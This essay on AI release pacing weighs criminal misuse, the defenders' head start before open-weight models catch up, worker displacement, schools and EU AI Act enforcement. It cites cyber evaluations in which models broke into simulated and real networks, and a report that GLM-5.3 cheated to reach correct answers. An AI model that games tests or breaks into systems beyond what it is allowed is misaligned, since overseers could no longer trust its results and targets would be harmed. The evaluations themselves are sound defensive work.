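Most of the evidence for slow adoption concerns organisations. Individuals took up AI much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, and two years after its launch Epoch AI concluded in *After the ChatGPT Moment* that people were adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Narayanan and Kapoor dismissed the comparisons behind such claims, arguing that Instagram and Facebook are useful only when other people have joined, that Spotify was initially open only by invitation, and that ChatGPT's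 first users were curious people who would try anything with enough publicity. They noted that a year later ChatGPT had apparently grown to only 200 million users.

By September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, at least six times as many, so growth has continued well beyond the first curious users. The figure doesn't measure how deeply people use AI, and someone who asks for a recipe once a week has changed little about her life. But it matters for institutions that have to respond to what individuals do. A school that adopts AI slowly, or decides not to buy it at all, may still have to adapt quickly because its pupils have it on their phones.

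Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI users lack a buffer that people had when they adopted the internet. The price of a computer and slow dial-up connections delayed home internet use, and by the time people could afford it, many had practised at work or at a friend's house. Developers now make new AI capabilities available to everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, although people feel much more pressure because they have to decide whether to use each new feature as soon as they hear of it.

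The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Zvi quotes at length, thinks the loss is much greater. He says human delays used to create automatic buffers between releases, which gave researchers and society time to test a model and strengthen their defences, but capabilities have begun to advance faster than that process. He wants companies to create artificial buffers instead. Part of his case depends on a forecast that AI systems will soon do all AI research. He extrapolated the rate of releases in a straight line to about one new frontier model a day by January 2027. That projection looks far too high, since the four largest American developers together were releasing nearly one model a week in November 2026, counting minor ones. But if he is right about automated research, OpenAI's argument for small steps would fail, because nobody can learn much from a model that is a day old. Narayanan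 and Kapoor expect real-world obstacles to limit even AI that improves itself, but they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such AI arrives.

Slow adoption is least reassuring when it comes to criminals. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers can do harm with a new tool without the long reorganisation that firms need. Suppose a criminal needs a week to start using a new model to find security holes, and a hospital needs nine months to approve and install a tool that finds them first. The hospital is exposed for more than eight months, during which OpenAI alone would release four newer models at its average 2026 pace. Even if the hospital skips some of those models, criminals can use each one to attack it.

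Kapoor and Narayanan therefore use a different argument for misuse, based on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. For years, anyone could download automated tools that found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet gave attackers a clear advantage for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They propose helping these organisations test and repair their systems, for example by paying security experts to report flaws.

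They oppose having governments decide which models companies may release. Nuclear non-proliferation was at least partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no equivalent. They estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would gain a few months at most. A government that wanted more time would have to control open-weight models and then research. They set a higher standard for measures that act on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burden companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. A mandatory interval between releases would do at least the first two, and an emergency order imposing one would do all three.

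But these critics of release restrictions regard voluntary testing before release as a modest measure, and say it could give defenders more time to prepare if companies and governments do it well. So even they can accept a short delay when defenders can use the time.

### Where this leaves the argument

OpenAI, Narayanan and Kapoor all accept that new capabilities call for changes in society and that those changes take time. The third premise, that the next level of capability arrives before the changes are complete, holds for schools, whose pupils can have a new model within days, and for firms that have only begun to adapt to the current one. But a new release matters less to a firm that hasn't started, because it can begin with the latest model.

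The fourth premise, that overlapping adjustments do extra harm, needs to be narrower. A firm that chooses when to adopt AI can avoid much of the overlap by skipping models. The premise remains plausible for a hospital under attack or an employee whose manager has just bought a new system, because neither has that choice.

These objections most weaken the claim that longer intervals would reduce the harm, and how much they weaken it depends on how a developer lengthens the interval. OpenAI's reasoning is a serious objection to keeping finished models private while building better ones, but not to building models more slowly, which OpenAI itself once said might be necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to doubt that a few months would make much difference to firms, which need years to adapt, but even a few months could matter to defenders.

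## The case for giving defenders a head start

A head start of a few months helps defenders only if attackers don't yet have the capability the defenders are preparing for. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) based a strategy on that head start. She was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous models away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model parameters and building safeguards into the models. She shared their fear that AI would make it much easier to hack a power grid or engineer a virus, but she thought their plan would become less effective and more invasive over more than a couple of years.

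### Why dangerous capabilities spread

Her argument depends on two cost trends. Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, so only a few companies can afford it, while matching any level already reached quickly gets cheaper, as it did with GPT-3. She estimated that a capability often takes only a couple of years to get from a world-class computing cluster to a laptop's gaming chip. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in August 2025 that this takes a year or less.

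A government can therefore keep track of the companies building the most advanced models, but not of everyone whose models reach a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the grid, because their number keeps growing. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

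She proposes using the time before the capability spreads to prepare. Her adaptation buffer begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do with AI and ends when the capability is widely available. In between, governments could teach power and water operators what attacks to expect and plan how the economy would recover from a major one. Against engineered viruses, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and pay for vaccines that work against many strains. Most of these measures don't require AI. She is not an expert in either field and offers them only as a sketch. Lehane has since announced OpenAI's support for a California bill that would require gene-synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards.

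A buffer gets longer if it ends later or begins earlier. To make it end later, Toner supports modest delays before a capability becomes openly available. She approved of the practice in 2025, when companies kept the most advanced models private and open equivalents followed months or years later. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that in 2026 Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, held back the parameters of its model GLM-5.3 while it finished its safety work.

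Companies can make a buffer begin earlier by forecasting specific dangers. Some already run trials to measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

A good forecast can give defenders as much extra time as a delay. Suppose a group of hospitals needs nine months to replace its most vulnerable systems, and open-weight models match a new attack capability six months after it first appears. The hospitals would have enough time if somebody forecast the capability three months before it appeared, or if developers held back the open models for an extra three months. Unlike the delay, the forecast wouldn't make anyone wait for those models. But the forecast helps only if the hospitals spend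 money on a threat they haven't yet seen.

Toner doesn't promise that the strategy will work. If AI advances so fast that society faces several new kinds of attack within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical upheaval, "I don't particularly like our chances", she writes. Even one threat could defeat the strategy if, for example, somebody found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She also doesn't apply the argument to the risk of people losing control of AI systems. Society has often adapted to new tools in the hands of criminals, she says, but it has no experience with machines more capable than people.

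### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Extra time helps defenders only if they know what to do with it. Bernardi and colleagues sort the possible measures by when they interrupt the harm. Avoidance makes harmful use of AI more difficult or expensive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage after it has succeeded.

They apply this to a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal secret documents and sell them to a foreign government. For avoidance, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments can make punishment more likely. To defend itself, the company can train staff, limit who can open sensitive files, use tools that warn of suspicious emails, and require a colleague to approve access. For remedy, it can plant false documents among the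 real ones so the buyer can't tell which to trust. A government can also give employees fewer reasons to work for the buyer, who often needs their know-how to understand the documents.

The same approach works for ordinary fraud. Suppose a fraudster uses AI to write to an accounts clerk, posing as one of her suppliers and asking her to send the next payment to a new bank account. Her employer can keep her name off its website, require her to phone the supplier before changing any bank details, and ask the bank to recall the money if she is fooled anyway. The employer could introduce the phone call within a week, but catching a fraudster who works from another country requires police forces to cooperate, which could take years to arrange. A short buffer may therefore be long enough for some measures and far too short for others.

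Bernardi and colleagues also describe a cycle that society has to repeat. Governments, companies and researchers identify a risk, compare possible responses, then carry out the best of them and check whether they work. In one early example, the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H paid for work on protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to get better at finding security flaws. The last step can be much slower than the others. Measures to reduce smoking, for example, took decades after people widely understood the harm. According to the paper, such delays happen because too few people understand the problem, the responsible organisations lack money or skills, or countries have to act together.

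### How long the buffer lasts

The clearest measure of how much time defenders have to prepare is the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can no longer monitor users, ban criminals or withdraw it.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the world's best models by four months on its general capabilities index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. Their test was generous, counting an open model as caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of recalculations of the index from resampled benchmark scores. When they required the open model's actual score to be higher, the estimated lag grew to six months.

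The gap in index points fits the longer estimate. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and a frontier that rises by 15 points a year takes a little over six months to gain 8 points. Even the longer estimate may be too short, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and companies don't always release their best closed models.

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates the lag for cyberattacks alone. AISI tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, and on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It concluded that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, although V4-Pro did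 worse than that on the simulated attack. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The simulation had no defenders, and AISI did little to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

Several groups have since tested GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) used a cyber index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a security flaw. The security company Irregular set the model 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on flaws in the Chrome browser and got a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for its own Claude Mythos Preview,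 *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports. Earlier, the American government's testing centre, CAISI, compared GLM-5.2's general and cyber abilities in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*.

| Ability tested | Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months | NIST |
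| Cyber overall | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months | NIST |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Attack on a simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber index, mainly exploits | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Attacks in several stages | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 8 months | Help Net Security |
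| Exploits for Chrome | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4–5 months | Kumari |

GLM-5.3 was therefore four to eight months behind, depending on what the testers asked of it. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in showing how close Z.ai is. Irregular also examined some of the model's successful searches for security flaws and found that about 80% relied partly on code the model had memorized in training. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so tests on well-known software can make both open and closed models look more capable than they are.

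The buffer ends when the best open model catches up with the closed ones, even if other open models are far behind, so for some narrow tasks it may already be over. In a November test described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, two Chinese open-weight models matched or beat five closed ones at finding flaws that the testers had planted in web applications. The test included no Anthropic models. Most open models are behind the leading ones, however. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American cyber assessment in July, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

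New capabilities also create new buffers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that Britain's AI Security Institute built with strong defences and no deliberate way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never gained control of the network, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, did so in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the network's protections, nobody was watching for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

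If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one of them could do the same in March or April 2027. The institute published its result on 1 December, nearly three months into that period. OpenAI had warned in August that Astra might be dangerous, but defenders could do more with the institute's specific result.

### The defender's window

OpenAI uses the same idea to urge companies to act quickly. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The following month, Brockman warned in *The Defender's Window* that ordinary attackers would soon have similar abilities, because open-weight models were only a few months behind. He wanted organisations to use those months to have AI search their systems for flaws and help fix them.

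He tried this on his personal website, where GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. A hospital can't do that so easily because, as OpenAI acknowledges, many frontline defenders have few staff, small budgets and complex, ageing systems. A joint letter that OpenAI published in August therefore asked governments to pay for the defence of essential services and to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments defensive AI and practical help. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* also warns that AI won't strengthen defenders automatically. OpenAI sells some of the tools that Brockman recommends, though he notes that competitors offer alternatives.

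Restricting access to new models may keep giving defenders short head starts. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that freely available models had made the debate over limiting access to Anthropic's Mythos pointless. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on Chrome exploits only two months later, which supports his view of that capability. But GPT-6 Astra then did something that Sol could not, and Interconnects AI, a commentary site, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep becoming able to do more.

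Delaying open models can also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated because attackers can adapt faster than hospitals, which Kapoor and Narayanan also accept. Delangue and Papadatos disagree about whether attackers or defenders would use an open model faster, and the answer probably differs between a technology company and a hospital. A delay is easier to justify when many of the likely targets are slow to adapt.

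### Why a buffer is not a release interval

A buffer is the time between two dates in the spread of one capability, rather than the time between two model releases. At its average pace in 2026, OpenAI would release about three new models during a six-month buffer. If none of them made a new kind of attack possible, defenders would have no reason to wait longer. If one could suddenly break into well-defended networks, a buffer for that capability would begin, perhaps while earlier buffers were still running. The argument therefore supports caution about particular capabilities, but not a fixed gap between all releases.

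We also can't infer much about how long defenders need from the length of a buffer. Open-weight developers such as Z.ai largely determine when it ends, and they may catch up before a hospital is ready. Spacing out closed releases could even make the buffer less useful. If OpenAI had withheld Astra from everyone, including defenders, for three months, and an open model had still caught up in March or April 2027, defenders would have had three or four months with Astra instead of six or seven. Withholding Astra would have gained time only if it also slowed the open-weight developers, for example because they train their models on the outputs of closed ones.

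Defenders gain most when they get a dangerous capability early and everyone else gets it late. Such a head start helps against misuse because criminals often have to wait for a model without safeguards. It does much less for a bookkeeper, whose clients can replace her with a safeguarded closed model the day it goes on sale. An accurate forecast could still give her more time to find other work.

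## How long workers and schools take to adapt

A forecast would help the bookkeeper only if it came early enough for her to change her line of work. Economists have not had enough time to measure how long that takes people who lose work to AI. But American workers' losses lasted more than a decade after both of two earlier shocks, competition from Chinese factories and the automation of routine jobs.

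### Losses after earlier shocks

China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 2% in 1990 to 12% in 2007. *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2014) used Social Security records to track how this affected American workers' earnings from 1992 to 2007, grouping workers by the industry they had worked in before the surge. An American industry might import more because its own factories were failing, so the paper used the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the increase that came from China. Workers from a heavily exposed industry (at the 75th percentile) earned less over the period than workers from a lightly exposed one (at the 25th), by a total of 46% of a year's starting pay.

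The average loss was half a year's pay over sixteen years, but low-paid workers and those new to their jobs lost much more. Well-paid workers changed employers with little loss of earnings, and when they left an employer they were more likely to leave manufacturing altogether. Low-paid workers mostly moved from one manufacturing industry to another, where they were again exposed to competition from Chinese imports.

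Few people seem to have adjusted by moving to another part of the country. *The China shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016) reported that the areas most exposed to Chinese competition still had lower wages and higher unemployment at least ten years after it began. According to *You Autor Know*, a critique from the Washington think tank AEI, the estimated effect tends to shrink by more than half once researchers fix problems in the original analyses. The critique concerns comparisons between areas, not the study that followed individuals, and a smaller effect would not necessarily mean a quicker recovery.

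Automation is a closer parallel to AI. In *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?*, Cortes (2016) used an American survey that interviews the same people over many years to study routine jobs, such as clerical and factory work, whose steps a machine can follow. Pay in those jobs fell relative to other jobs, and in the long run people who left them had faster pay growth than those who stayed. In a later summary, Cortes adds that men who stayed fell behind even those who left for less skilled manual work.

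Lehr and Restrepo (2024) used the same data in *Optimal Gradualism* to estimate that the incomes of people who held routine jobs in 1985 had fallen 16% behind those of similar people in other jobs by 2007. Because the estimate uses income rather than hourly wages, it includes people who were out of work.

### From lost pay to years

Lehr and Restrepo estimated the reallocation rate, the share of workers in a disrupted job who move to other work each year, from workers' losses. The people who held routine jobs in 1985 bore about 70% of the fall in pay for those jobs. If they had been able to leave quickly, most would have been doing other work by 2007, and the fall would have done them little lasting harm. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the 70% figure fits a reallocation rate of only 2.7% a year. Similar reasoning gave them 1.8% a year for workers facing Chinese imports and 3% for workers in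 Colombia, which cut its tariffs sharply between 1990 and 1992.

If the rate *r* is constant, the share of workers still in the disrupted job after *t* years is e^(−*rt*), and half of the original workers have left after 0.693/*r* years. For routine jobs, where *r* is 0.027, that takes about 26 years.

| Shock | Reallocation rate | Moved within six months | Time for half to move | Time for half to move or retire |
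|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation of routine jobs, US | 2.7% a year | 1.3% | 26 years | 15 years |
| Chinese imports, US | 1.8% a year | 0.9% | 39 years | 18 years |
| Tariff cuts, Colombia | 3% a year | 1.5% | 23 years | 14 years |

The last column adds the 2% a year that Lehr and Restrepo allow for generational turnover, as older workers retire and younger ones start out in other jobs.

At the rate for routine jobs, a six-month release hold would give about 13 in 1,000 displaced workers time to move to equally good work. The LessWrong contributor who proposed an adaptive limit allowed 5 to 10 years for a whole economy to adjust. In that time, between 13% and 24% would have moved, or between a fifth and just over a third if we count retirements. A hold could still help people who have not yet lost any work by letting them keep their current pay for six more months. But if AI displaces people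 as earlier automation did, most of them would need decades to find equally good work.

These times depend on the strong assumption that every worker has the same chance of leaving each year, regardless of age or how long ago the shock happened. Workers who can leave easily probably go first, so a constant rate may understate movement in the early years and overstate it later. The 26-year estimate also extrapolates beyond the data, which cover 1985 to 2007.

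Lehr and Restrepo estimated their rate of 1.3% every six months from workers' incomes, not from counts of job changes. They assume that anyone who leaves a disrupted job immediately earns as much as workers the shock did not affect. A clerk who becomes a care assistant on lower pay has changed jobs, but her lower income reduces the estimated rate. The rate is therefore a better guide to how fast incomes recover than to how fast people change jobs, and more than 1.3% of routine workers may well change jobs in six months. It is also an average across very different groups. Sales workers bore only 18% of the fall in pay for their kind of work, while the other routine groups bore between 71% and 96%, though Lehr and Restrepo consider the estimates for single groups noisy.

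Help can change how fast displaced workers recover. Hyman studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme that offers them retraining and longer unemployment benefits. The programme assigns applications to officials more or less at random, and some officials are more lenient than others, so Hyman could compare similar workers who did and did not receive help. Those who did earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, although by the end of that period their annual earnings were no longer higher.

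### Why some transitions wait for the young

Lehr and Restrepo's rates describe how fast people recover when their jobs decline, but recovery also depends on whether they can do the jobs that are growing. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) studied this in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* by comparing two periods of American history. Electricity and assembly lines transformed manufacturing after 1900, and computers and communications technology spread through offices after 1980. For each period, they used census records of working men aged 16 to 64 to measure how employment changed in the occupations most closely tied to the new technology.

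The labour market adjusted quickly to the new factories. Employment in manufacturing occupations had already grown strongly by 1920, and men aged 30 to 64 moved into them nearly as readily as younger men. The labour market adjusted much more slowly to computers. In the occupations that used computers most, pay rose during the 1980s, a sign that employers wanted more workers, but employment did not grow faster than elsewhere until after 2000. Men under 30 accounted for nearly all of that growth. Over forty years, the shift into these occupations was about half as large as the earlier shift into manufacturing.

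Adão and colleagues attribute much of the difference to skill specificity, which is how much the skills a new technology requires differ from those people already use at work. They compared occupations by how much manual, routine and cognitive work each involved, and found that manufacturing jobs in 1900 were much more similar to other jobs than computer-intensive jobs were in 1980. A craftsman could apply much of what he knew to a factory machine, but few jobs in 1980 prepared anyone to write software. When experienced workers cannot switch, pay in the new occupations rises, young people train for them, and the adjustment lasts as long as it takes one generation to replace another. At the rate Lehr and Restrepo use, 2% of the workforce is replaced each year, so replacing half of it takes about 35 years.

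They had no detailed data on what people did at work in 1900, so they assumed that occupations that were relatively manual or cognitive in the late twentieth century had also been so at its start. Two episodes are also not many to base a general rule on. But the finding on age holds more widely, since employment in computer-intensive occupations grew faster among younger workers in all 17 developed countries they examined.

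In a 2025 article, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar suggested that people may be able to use language models with the skills they already have, which would make the transition faster than the one to computers, but that more advanced AI may need specialised skills. In that case, the adjustment would again depend on new workers entering the workforce.

AI's ease of use matters most to people who keep their jobs. A lawyer who can write an email can use a chatbot, so she can adapt within her own job much faster than a clerk in 1980 could become a programmer. Ease of use does not help a translator whose clients no longer need her. Her prospects depend on how close her skills are to those needed in growing jobs, and they are not close if those jobs are in nursing or plumbing. The shift to computers also relied on young people entering the growing occupations. If employers now give AI the work they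 used to give beginners, young people may have the most trouble getting started, even though they adapted most easily last time.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed monthly American payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million employees, up to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how much of their work language models could do. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while employment in the other three fifths rose by about 10%. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

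The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and it is largest in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them instead of helping them with it. It grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, but it would have narrowed if the labour market had been catching up. The 10% growth elsewhere may be a kind of adaptation, if young people who would once have become programmers found other work. But that growth has not made up for the loss, since total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample was about 2% lower than in November 2022, while employment in every older group had grown.

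Studies of other countries disagree. In France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen since late 2022 by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed (Bertheau, *Après ChatGPT, moins d’embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l’avenir ?*, 2026). In Germany, the ifo Institute found that full-time employment among people aged 20 to 24 fell by 14% in highly exposed occupations, although total employment in those occupations grew, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Eurofound, an EU agency, found no disproportionate effect on the young across the 27 member states. Hiring slowed after 2022 for both younger and older workers, and by similar proportions in the occupations that use AI most.

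In Canada, youth hiring fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that Statistics Canada found the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in those jobs, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs that AI could more easily take over. A weak market for young workers explains that pattern better than AI does.

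It is also unclear whether AI caused the American gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that it did, and they found that the gap shrinks when they control for education. Some of it opened before ChatGPT, and it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used unemployment insurance records to show that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations started rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and then levelled off. The risk followed interest rates closely, and once they took those into account, the period after ChatGPT added almost nothing. Unemployment records miss graduates who have never had a job, so they also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts, and this difference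 also appeared before ChatGPT.

Remote work may also explain the fall in junior hiring, because it makes beginners harder to supervise and train. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The jobs that people can do from home are largely those that AI can help with (the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77), so estimates of AI's effect that leave out remote work may include some of the effect of remote work. When they tested the two separately, each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers by 2025. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and often disappeared.

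Brynjolfsson and colleagues also controlled for remote work and interest rates, and the gap they found persisted. It has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Lambert and Schindler examined hiring, with data ending in 2025, while the payroll records measure employment up to the middle of 2026. Remote work and AI may also both be contributing. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, from the economics newsletter Forked Lightning, argues that the pandemic broke junior office jobs into separate digital tasks, which made them easier to hand over to AI.

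Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, either against previous summers or compared with older graduates, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Unemployment should have risen if AI had already shut large numbers of graduates out of work. Graduates who settle for a job outside their field would not count as unemployed, though, so the findings are compatible with a gap in occupations exposed to AI.

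Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked Danish surveys on AI use to official employment records. Most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, yet two years after ChatGPT's release the effect on earnings and hours was at most 2% in either direction. Employers had reorganised tasks, for instance by adding the checking of AI output, and some users had moved into better-paid occupations. This suggests that staff can take on new tasks within two years without changing jobs, although the evidence covers an early and fairly weak generation of models.

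Freelancers can feel the effects much sooner, since clients can just stop ordering work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of an online labour platform where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Demand for machine learning programming rose on such platforms.

Nobody can yet estimate a reallocation rate for AI as Lehr and Restrepo did for routine jobs, because their method starts from a lasting loss of income. The Danish study found no such loss, and in the American payroll data the change so far is in employment, not in base pay. The adaptation times of 15 to 40 years therefore come entirely from other shocks. Adjustment to AI may be faster if most people adapt within their jobs, as they have in Denmark, or slower if better models keep disrupting the occupations that displaced workers move into, as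 Chinese imports did for low-paid factory workers.

### Schools and universities

In one respect, universities have had less catching up to do than one might expect. Frank and colleagues matched graduates to millions of university syllabi from 2017 or earlier, at least five years before ChatGPT. Graduates whose courses had covered more of the work that language models can do found jobs faster after ChatGPT's release, and earned more if their first job was in an occupation highly exposed to AI. Students who choose such courses may differ from others in ways that help them get hired, and the pay figures are estimates. Still, the results are the opposite of what one would expect if AI had made the old courses useless.

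Using payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which can be taught in a classroom and tested in an exam, while experienced workers gained in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice. If this continues, schools will have to reconsider what they teach as well as how they stop pupils cheating.

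How fast workers and schools can adapt depends on what has to change. Schools can set a rule in weeks. New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023 and dropped the ban in May. Training teachers takes longer. The research organisation RAND surveyed American school districts and found that just under a quarter had trained teachers in using AI by autumn 2023, and nearly half by autumn 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's release. Districts with few poor pupils were well ahead of those with many.

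Rewriting a curriculum takes longer still. England's government commissioned a review in July 2024 and received the final report in November 2025. It planned to start teaching the new curriculum in September 2028, more than four years after the review began. The review covered every subject, and AI was not the main reason for it, so a narrower revision could be quicker. Even once teaching starts, pupils take years to move through a new curriculum. Children who start school in September 2028 will take their GCSEs, the national exams at 16, in 2040.

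At its average pace in 2026, OpenAI would release about 27 models between the start of that review and the first lesson. Even at one release a year there would be four, so a curriculum on this timetable cannot keep up with individual models. It would have to teach what is likely to stay useful through several of them and leave teachers free to change the rest.

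## How long laws and defences take to catch up

Like curriculum writers, lawmakers start drafting with models in mind that are old by the time their work takes effect. After a law passes, companies still need technical standards that set out how to comply, and regulators need staff who can check. Problems with both have delayed the European Union's AI Act.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when OpenAI's best model was GPT-3. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few and putting heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. It had no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and national governments were still working on the text. By the time they reached a deal in December 2023, they had added separate rules for general-purpose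 models.

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The first bans applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those rules until 2 August 2026, more than five years after proposing the Act. About three weeks later, on 24 August, its AI Office sent model providers the first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Few people are available to follow up on them, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

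The AI Act's high-risk duties, the core of the original proposal, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU had asked its standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical standards by August 2025, but they missed that date, and the European Commission concluded that the delay put the start of the duties in jeopardy. Some governments were also late in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the duties, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the new law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as lifts and medical devices from 2 August 2028, more than seven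 years after the Act was proposed.

More money could have paid for more of the standards writers' time, but the committees that write European standards, made up of experts from companies and national bodies, would still have had to reach consensus.

A narrower rule took much less time. While negotiating the postponement, legislators added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. The ban started to apply less than a year later, on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Most people can recognise what it forbids without a technical standard, but the Commission's guidelines on how to apply it are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

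### New York and Illinois

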